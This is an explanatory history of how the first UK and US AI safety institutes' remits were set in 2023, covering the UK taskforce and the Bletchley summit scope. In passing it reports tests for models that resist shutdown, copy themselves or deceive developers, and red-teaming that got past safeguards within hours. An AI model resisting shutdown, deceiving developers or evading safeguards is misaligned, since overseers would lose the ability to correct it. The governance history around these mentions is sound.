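# How the mandates of the first AI safety institutes were drawn in late 2023

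## What governments were deciding in autumn 2023

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems to find out what harm they could do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in early November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies with a defined safety remit and no regulatory powers. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

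Each government had to define its institute's purpose. Much of the argument was about whether a safety institute should deal only with the most capable models and the worst things they might do, or also with harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The argument continued after 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance, objects that renaming the UK institute removed bias and wider societal harms from its scope and so left the affected public with less opportunity to challenge it.

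### Foundation models

For a long time an AI product did one job. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives the example in its explainer *What is a foundation model?* (2023) of a bank's model that predicts which borrowers will default but cannot also chat with the bank's customers. To build a foundation model, a developer trains one large model on a very broad body of data, often billions of words from the internet, and then adapts it to particular jobs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University, introduced the term.

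The initial training usually needs no human labelling. The developer hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the training process adjusts the model according to how wrong the prediction was. This is repeated many times. Other companies can then "fine-tune" the model by training it a little further on examples of their own task, or give it written instructions. By mid-2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a language-learning app and an assistant for blind people all used OpenAI's GPT-4.

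Building many products on one base model is awkward for governments, because a flaw in the model passes to every product and developers do not know in advance what a larger model will be able to do. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and it could pick up a new task from a written description, an ability that nobody had specifically trained into it or anticipated. Bommasani and colleagues noted that it is easier to reason about the social effects of a specific system with specific users than about those of a model that people may adapt to unforeseen uses. A government could therefore examine uses one sector at a time, or examine the model itself before all its uses were known.

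Officials needed names for the models that worried them most. The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The White House created a category of "dual-use foundation models" for large models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier. People often used the amount of training computation as a rough proxy.

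### Why the question came up in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late March 2023, the British newspaper The Independent wrote that systems like it were quickly becoming part of everyday life. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

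Some AI researchers were already worried that AI could cause a catastrophe before heads of government took up the issue in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

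An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that existing tests measured things like gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. Very few tested for extreme harm, which they put on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They wanted developers to add tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting holes in software or helping someone build a weapon. They also wanted tests for alignment, to check whether a model would use such abilities harmfully of its own accord or resist being shut down.

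A government that decides to set up an AI testing body still has to decide which harms the body will test for. Two early tests, both reported by the same small team at the UK institute, show how much those harms can differ. The AI Safety Institute (2024) put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That bears on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, though answering questions is a long way from making one. In the other test, researchers asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

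Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The term comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the attacker. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) broadened it to cover any structured search for flaws, such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this went far beyond the usual security meaning. When the AI Safety Institute red-teamed a model with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting got past the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

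Testing a model on its own has limits that affect what an institute can cover. Shevlane and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because model tests reveal less about them. Araujo and colleagues report a more critical argument from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, that testing a model in isolation does not show its effects on the sectors and people that end up using it. A body that relies mainly on model tests will probably lean towards harms that those tests can detect, whatever its formal mandate. They can detect some kinds of bias, as the career-advice test demonstrates, but not the effect of automated hiring on a whole labour market.

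### What a mandate fixes

A public body's mandate defines which systems and harms it covers, what functions it performs and what powers it has. These powers are the main difference between a regulator and a standards or testing body.

A regulator enforces rules, and can typically demand information and penalise those who break the law. The European Union's AI Office is the nearest example among the bodies that deal with advanced models. Araujo and colleagues found that it was the only institution of the safety-institute type explicitly linked to a regulatory process. A standards body writes down agreed methods, such as a procedure for checking a credit-scoring model for bias. Companies can ignore a standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it, but regulators often use standards to define good practice.

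A testing body examines systems and reports what it finds. The UK institute described itself as "not a regulator" but a "secondary check" on companies' own work. It does not declare any system safe, and the company still decides whether to release a model. The institute also relies on companies to give it access. Araujo and colleagues think its place in government probably helps, since a company that refuses a voluntary request may bring stronger rules on itself. They also think the institutes have benefited from having no powers, which has kept them small, expert and out of some political fights. The drawback is that no one is required to act on a bad result.

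It is also much easier to list many harms in a founding document than to hire enough people to work on them. In February 2024 the UK institute had about two dozen researchers and acknowledged that it could not evaluate every model that companies released.

### What already existed

Both governments had earlier policy work to build on. On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It created no AI regulator and proposed no new law at first. Existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply five principles in their own fields. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe and hard to break, and they should treat people fairly. The organisations behind them should be open about how the systems work. Someone should be accountable for each system, and anyone it harms should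 be able to challenge the outcome and have it put right.

This scheme clearly covered discrimination. In one of the government's examples, the financial and equality regulators would promote standards on bias to firms that score people for loans or jobs.

The government admitted that foundation models fitted its regulatory approach badly. Large language models, the kind that work mainly with text, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". But it thought specific regulatory action "premature" because it feared stifling innovation. It promised to monitor the models through a central risk unit, whose brief included existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size.

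The government also found that many regulators lacked expertise in AI, and it put off any legal duty on them to take account of the principles. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complained in 2023 that most of the activity and investment was bypassing these overstretched regulators, at a time when the government was funding a new taskforce on foundation models. His complaint matters because ministers would later say that the white paper was dealing with bias and similar harms. *UK AI regulation*, a guide by the law firm RPC, reports that ministers went on to plan a bill for the most advanced models but missed its expected date of late 2024.

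The American starting point was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI in any sector, and it divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's setting and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers assessing those risks, and "manage" covers acting on them. It does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept.

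The framework interprets harm very broadly, to include harm to individuals, communities, the environment and the planet. NIST's announcement gave examples ranging from online chatbots to the results of job and loan applications, and Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said that the framework should advance civil rights "rather than restricting or damaging" them. The US institute therefore joined an agency that had just spent 18 months on a document about AI harms of every kind. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce, and the UK government had already assigned many of those harms to other bodies.

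### The choice

A government can restrict which models an institute examines, which harms it looks for, or both. People tend to describe these two decisions as a single choice between catastrophic risk and present harm.

Supporters of a narrow remit argued that the most advanced models were changing fast, governments were far behind, and expertise was scarce, so a small specialist body would do the most good by concentrating on those models. They thought other harms could go to bodies that already dealt with them. The UK government took this position in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the paper that set the scope of the Bletchley summit.

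The case for a broader remit began with people AI had already harmed. Executive Order 14110 referred to discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare", and on this view a government that promises safe AI has an obligation to those people now. A broader remit also has a technical argument in its favour, because if products inherit the flaws of a foundation model, it makes sense to look for those flaws in the model.

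A narrow remit works as a division of labour only if other bodies can do the work the institute leaves to them. Otherwise, some harms are no one's responsibility. Advocates of a broad remit face the question of whether a few dozen specialists can take on everything without doing all of it superficially.

Governments also took positions in between. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the summit, listed societal harms among the risks of frontier AI, alongside misuse and loss of control (the risk that an advanced system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it). Similarly, the UK institute's early work was restricted to advanced systems but included some testing for bias.

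### Timeline, April to November 2023

- 24 April: The UK government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 7 September: Ministers rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce, a change they explain to Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
- 25 September: The UK government publishes the scope paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 26 October: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak says that the UK will establish an AI safety institute.
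- 27 October: Six companies publish their safety policies at the UK government's request.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November: Vice President Kamala Harris gives a speech on AI in London.
- 1 November: The US government announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 1 November: Governments at the summit issue the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November: The UK launches its AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day.

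## The UK taskforce: from building AI capability to testing for danger, April to October 2023

The UK institute began as a body to promote the use of AI in the British economy. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which would build national capability and help public services use the technology. By the end of October, the taskforce had a new name and its researchers were about to present the risks of AI to world leaders.

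### £100 million for adoption

Ministers set out the original plan in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They wanted "sovereign" capability, a national capacity that public services could draw on, and wider adoption of foundation models by businesses across the economy. They did not say whether "sovereign" included a British-built rival to GPT-4. The taskforce would spend on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers talked about quicker hospital diagnoses and giving teachers more time to teach. They modelled the taskforce on the one that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it would report directly to Sunak and Donelan.

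Safety was also part of the plan, mostly as a way to get people to use AI. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop", because businesses and the public would then trust the technology enough to adopt it. Ministers did not list any harms for the taskforce to look for, and the announcement did not mention biological weapons or discrimination.

### The companies' promise of access

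The emphasis shifted to danger within weeks, apparently at Sunak's prompting. In May he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the conversation began with economic opportunities, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He also got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even" the three executives.

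Sunak (2023) made the agreement public on 12 June in the *PM London Tech Week speech*, announcing that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He also said that the £100 million meant Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. Seven weeks earlier, that money had been for infrastructure and procurement. Sunak still promised to use AI in schools and hospitals, but he presented that as a separate part of his strategy and gave the taskforce the safety research.

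TIME reports that officials and companies had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" but not the technical details. The government first asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters), which would have let officials examine the models' inner workings. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have wanted the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request.

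That left the worry that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies eventually agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, testers would ask it about a harmless one that required the same skills.

In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Jack Clark took a similar view of how much access the job required. He estimated that about 90% of the testing would need only an interface for sending prompts to a model. Clark was writing in a personal capacity, but he worked for Anthropic, which had a stake in the answer. The later retreat by officials suggests that he was roughly right about the tests they wanted to run in 2023, although they gave up the option of running deeper ones.

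Public descriptions of the deal became more generous, but the details stayed vague. In September the taskforce's chair wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access". At the end of October he wrote of "early and deeper access" and said that his team had been working with the companies since June to secure it. The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

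### Ian Hogarth

On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written the State of AI report, an annual review of the field, since 2018. Ministers now described safety research as "a key focus" for the months before the summit, but they still expected the taskforce to help build British capability.

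Two months earlier, Hogarth (2023) had warned in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times, that a few private companies were racing to build a superintelligent system that could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He had counted fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the leading laboratories in 2021. He had also signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. As a thought experiment, he proposed that governments confine attempts to build such a system to one highly secure facility and outlaw all others.

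The essay also covers harms that were already happening, such as deepfakes and the suicide of a Belgian man after conversations with a chatbot. Hogarth knew that some researchers thought talk of extinction distracted people from biased and inaccurate systems already in use. He answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive" and that people should tackle both urgently. A reader in April 2023 could therefore have expected him to run a taskforce with a fairly wide remit, although most of the essay is about catastrophe.

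In office, Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce would give priority to near-term risks, such as cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023). He said companies were investing heavily in better coding tools, which would also help attackers. He declined to say what access to models the government had obtained.

The profile also best explains what happened to the "sovereign" ambition. Hogarth accepted that Britain could not compete with the technology giants at training frontier models, because companies were spending $100 million "just on a single training run". The taskforce's entire budget was about $126 million. Safety research was much cheaper, so a government could hope to contribute something useful. £100 million was enough to fund a respectable testing team, so the budget favoured testing whatever Sunak thought about the risks.

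Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies his team would test. As a condition of the job, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had been worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but right.

### September: a new name and a security board

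The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) came out on 7 September, 11 weeks into Hogarth's tenure. He said the prime minister had given the taskforce the mission of building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The taskforce had been renamed, he explained, because more capable systems might make some risks much worse. A model that wrote software nearly as well as a person could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and one that was better at modelling biology could increase the threat from biological weapons. He argued that a neutral party had to test for these risks, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

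The new name covered a narrower range of systems. A modest model that a local council might use to sort benefit claims could count as a foundation model, but not as frontier AI. Five days later, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He expected the number of models on the scale of GPT-4 to grow from one to about ten by the middle of 2024, and he was concerned about how safe it would be for such capabilities to spread that quickly.

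The new advisory board had seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and leader of the medical profession
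- Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, as vice-chair

Three of the seven were security officials. Hogarth appointed Stokes-Lampard to speak for people who would use AI in their work. Nobody on the board came from a civil rights or consumer organisation. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) noted that the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce in the same week. The TUC taskforce planned to draft a law to protect workers, a subject that Hogarth's report does not cover.

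The first partners were mostly specialists in extreme risks. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how AI could affect hacking, in work led by the software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May statement on extinction, would help the taskforce work with other scientists. The exception was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. It lent the taskforce its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models.

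Hogarth's report doesn't mention sovereign capability or pilots in public services, though both formally remained part of the taskforce's work. In the policy statement to UK Parliament on 19 September, ministers still expected the taskforce's teams to "strengthen UK AI capability and deliver public sector use cases", alongside their safety research. For a few weeks, the government was describing the taskforce in two ways. Those functions were divided later, when ministers turned the taskforce into an institute.

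### October: four areas of risk

The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) appeared on 30 October, two days before the summit. Hogarth promised ten-minute demonstrations in four areas: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, meaning jumps in ability that nobody has foreseen. He expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024, and thought these models might produce another such jump. Ministers had chosen only two of the four areas, misuse and loss of control, for the summit itself.

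He announced two prominent recruits. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence and on safety procedures for future models. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, and had led a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference that summer. She had also run Twitter's machine learning ethics team. At the taskforce she would work on safety infrastructure and evaluate effects on society.

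The taskforce now had 11 partners. The two new ones were Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers, and OpenMined, which builds tools for sharing access to data and models. The taskforce had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that would let taskforce researchers run larger experiments. This was probably the closest thing to the national capability planned in April, although Hogarth presented it as equipment for safety research. The six months that ministers had allowed for the first public-service pilots had just run out, and he did not mention any pilots.

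### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years' experience. The total passed 50 years in September and reached 150 by 30 October.

This is good evidence that a government department could recruit AI researchers quickly, something many people had doubted. In the September report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, saying that nobody in government could get the technology right. Recruitment was evidently still difficult. Hogarth had told TIME that lower salaries had not put off many good candidates, but by October he was saying that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join.

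The 150-year total is much less useful as a measure of what the team could do. Hogarth gave no headcount, and fifteen people with ten years of experience each produce the same figure as fifty people with three. He also did not explain whether part-time academics, such as research director Yarin Gal, who kept his post at Oxford, counted in full. Nor does the total show whether the team had ever built a reliable test.

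The choice of unit also matters for the mandate. A virologist, or a lawyer with twenty years of discrimination cases, would presumably add nothing to a total of "frontier AI research" experience. In 2023 the people who added most to that total had worked at the big laboratories or at the small non-profits that studied catastrophic risk. Hogarth's September report mentions recruits from DeepMind and Microsoft, and from safety research groups such as Redwood Research.

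### Did the staff narrow the remit?

Some critics thought those people had pulled the taskforce towards their own concerns. The Citizens, a campaigning non-profit, argued this in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), published on the same day as the second progress report. It objected that the taskforce was prioritising frontier AI over "real and present risks" from existing systems. It pointed to members with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. It also pointed to links with industry, such as Hassabis's investment in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded.

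The industry links are more serious, because Hogarth argued for a government team on the grounds that the companies needed a neutral examiner. DSIT did not reply when The Citizens asked how its rules on conflicts of interest worked in practice. But the article does not identify a decision that any of these people influenced. Shared funders and former employers show where the taskforce was recruiting, but they do not show who set its remit.

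The dates also count against the critics' account, because ministers changed the taskforce's purpose before they hired people who suited it. Sunak redescribed the £100 million as safety money on 12 June, when DSIT had one frontier researcher and six days before his government announced Hogarth's appointment. A critic could reply that Sunak changed his emphasis after meeting the heads of three AI companies, and that Clifford, who was advising on the taskforce from April, was already close to the industry. But that reply is more about access to the prime minister than about the taskforce's staff.

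Staff and partners probably did affect the balance of the work once it was under way. Four of the 11 partners (ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research) specialised in catastrophic risks or loss of control. Trail of Bits, RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific brought expertise in security. Only the Collective Intelligence Project joined specifically to work on social evaluations. Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* urged the taskforce to prioritise reviews that need state backing, such as those on national security or biosecurity.

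Clark made a reasonable argument for that order of priorities, ranking tests for misuse and misalignment above tests for effects on society. He pointed out that a government can check a model's answers against classified information, whereas universities and think tanks were already studying bias and had at least as much to offer there as the taskforce. He admitted it would be a "missed opportunity" to study a model's harms without asking how they might spread through society. His argument depends on those other groups having good access to the models and someone in government who listens to them.

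The taskforce's documents from September onwards offer support for the opposite view, that social evaluation was part of the job all along. Siddarth and Huang joined to work on it, ministers told Parliament that partnerships would help assess "major societal risks", and by October the taskforce had Chowdhury and a set of demonstrations on societal harm. This was a small part of the work, but more than the April plan had contained. The taskforce had started with no list of harms to cut down, and between April and October it lost the job of spreading AI through the economy and public services.

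In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also objected to that loss, concluding that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee wanted more support for British companies and universities, and it asked ministers to look into a sovereign language model, an idea close to the one Sunak and Donelan had announced ten months earlier. It also wanted more attention to near-term risks, with better safeguards against discrimination.

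### What those involved have said since

Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Hogarth stayed on as chair when the taskforce became an institute and was still in the post in 2026.

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias, Hogarth insisted that its "focus from the start has been on security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, pointed out that the institute had also explicitly worked on societal issues and invited grant applications on them. Hogarth's own reports from 2023 partly support his claim. Cyberattacks and biological weapons come first in both, and nearly half of his advisory board were security officials. But he also put societal harm on his list for the summit and presented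 Chowdhury as one of his two main recruits. The focus in April 2023, if that counts as the start, was on adoption.

Khlaaf, who had led the Trail of Bits work, was by 2025 chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The renamed institute was forming a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that it might investigate the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks could clear unsafe systems for military use. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry, whereas the taskforce had from the beginning needed the leading companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models.

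In 2026 Sunak was still making Hogarth's argument, telling The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." By then Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, and government funding had reached £360 million. The New York Times described the institute's main subjects as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Some of the social strand has therefore survived. In a December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute covered the growing persuasiveness of AI models and their emotional effects on users, and found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

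## The UK's choice of two risks for the Bletchley summit

While the taskforce was hiring people to test models, ministers had to decide what to ask other governments to discuss at Bletchley Park. On 25 September 2023 the UK government published its scope paper, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set the agenda for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. Sunak did not announce an institute for another month, but the government's argument in the paper for leaving bias and misinformation to other bodies is also the argument for a narrow safety institute.

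### Where the definition of frontier AI came from

The government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, officials can apply the label without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

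Researchers had already tried other definitions that year. In May, Shevlane and colleagues loosely defined the frontier as models whose capabilities were close to or above the average of the best existing models, and which differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They included the second condition because researchers understand new kinds of model less well, but the UK government left it out.

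In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by their potential danger in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They used the term for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. This definition ties the rules to the reason for having them, but they acknowledged that someone has to judge how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities instead.

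The group also considered a simple threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, an amount they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. As algorithms improve, equally capable models can be trained with less computation and fall below such a threshold. The UK government later cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the computation needed each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold.

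The closest match to the British wording came from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the group's definition of frontier models: large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covered nothing the companies were already selling, because no existing model can exceed the best existing model. The UK version has "match or exceed", so it covered GPT-4.

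The term "frontier AI" did not come from OpenAI alone, though employees of the leading companies helped to write all three earlier definitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that OpenAI had coined the term in a white paper on 6 July, and that critics saw it as a way to keep current products out of regulation. But that paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had 24 authors, including academics and think-tank researchers as well as staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Shevlane and colleagues had been writing about "frontier" models since May. Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth, who both joined the taskforce that autumn, co-wrote both research papers. The government said openly that it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

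### From every harm to two risks

The government noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and offered a broad one, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. Under this definition, a hiring program that rejects a woman because of her sex is a safety problem.

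Ministers then limited both the systems and the harms on the agenda. The systems were frontier AI and a few dangerous specialised programs, and a diagram put low-risk specialised systems and "sub-frontier" foundation models out of scope. The harms were misuse and loss of control. Misuse included cases such as someone using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. Loss of control, which the government described in one sentence without an example, meant risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

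The hiring program fails both tests. A frontier model that gives poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice passes the first test but fails the second, which limits the harms covered. That limit would therefore have kept discrimination off the agenda even if ministers had included every AI system. It probably mattered more than the word "frontier", which critics attacked most.

The government chose these two risks because they were among the few harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier" and needed an urgent international conversation. Shevlane and colleagues had chosen almost the same pair, misuse and misalignment, because they thought these risks required new kinds of tests, whereas existing tests of accuracy and reliability could already catch a model that was bad at an important job.

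There were also grounds for urgency. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a July 2023 post in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that nobody had a way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. They hoped to develop technical solutions by 2027. The Centre for Future Generations, which considered the focus on frontier AI understandable, cited a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection AI, that within 18 months his company would train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones. If such forecasts were even roughly right, governments had good reason to meet before the models arrived.

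### The exception for dangerous narrow systems

A narrow AI system performs one task or a few. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow systems from their definition, even dangerous ones. One example was a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for highly toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws suited such systems better, because the people who build them intend the harm or can at least foresee it.

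The UK government decided to include narrow AI models in the summit's scope, and its diagram gave models for bioengineering as an example. It argued that nobody could be sure how general the riskiest future systems would be. A general model might also use narrow ones as tools. For instance, a language model could operate a protein-design program for someone who lacked the skill to run it.

This exception was sensible, and it shows that ministers were selecting risks by the severity of a possible event, not by the number of people AI was already harming. A narrow system qualified if it could contribute to a catastrophe, but not if it wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits.

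### Were other forums dealing with the rest?

Ministers said they did not want to "minimise" misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation. They thought that existing international processes and each country's own policies could deal with these best, and that the summit should not duplicate them. They named four international forums:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles and research on AI policy.
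- The Global Partnership on AI brings governments and experts together to work on the responsible use of AI.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, was negotiating a treaty on AI.
- The G7 countries had started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 to agree on an approach to generative AI.

Donelan defended this division of labour on a Politico podcast, saying that the global discussions had included no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". In a commentary published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, critics replied that many well-resourced organisations, often connected to technology companies, already focused on frontier and catastrophic risks. Both points can be true, since Donelan presumably meant talks between governments and her critics meant private organisations. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence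 think tank RUSI, later supported her view, describing Bletchley as a complement to wider work at the United Nations, the OECD and elsewhere.

This is a fairly convincing reason for keeping a two-day agenda short, but it is much less convincing as a claim that someone else had the means to do the remaining work. The government gave no figures for the money or staff that any of the four forums devoted to these harms, and did not claim that any of them could test an unreleased model. Its own taskforce had £100 million, and three leading companies had promised it early access to their models. The forums mainly produced principles, reports and, in the Council of Europe's case, a draft treaty. These can help governments agree on what fair treatment requires, but governments cannot use them to find out whether a company's next model will discriminate.

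That gap matters more for bias in a frontier model than for a bank's lending model. A national regulator can examine the lending model, but the AI companies had promised the taskforce access to their frontier models. Ministers therefore set aside some harms that their own taskforce was in the best position to study, and the taskforce later did a little of that work.

At home, the government relied on its March white paper. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, objected that it "makes no regulatory changes". The paper left the work to regulators that often lacked expertise in AI. Before the summit, the government promised an update on its approach later that year, so in November the domestic half of the argument still depended largely on future policy.

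The division between forums also became less clear over time. Ministers had cited the OECD for its work on other harms, but by February 2025 it was working on frontier risks too. That month, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK institute and the OECD's AI unit jointly convened experts to discuss when the risks of frontier AI become unacceptable. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the meeting.

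### The discussion paper of 25 October

A week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a much longer discussion paper on capabilities and risks. Of its three headings for individual risks, "societal harms" comes first, before misuse and loss of control. The government said the paper was not a policy position. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, from the taskforce's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

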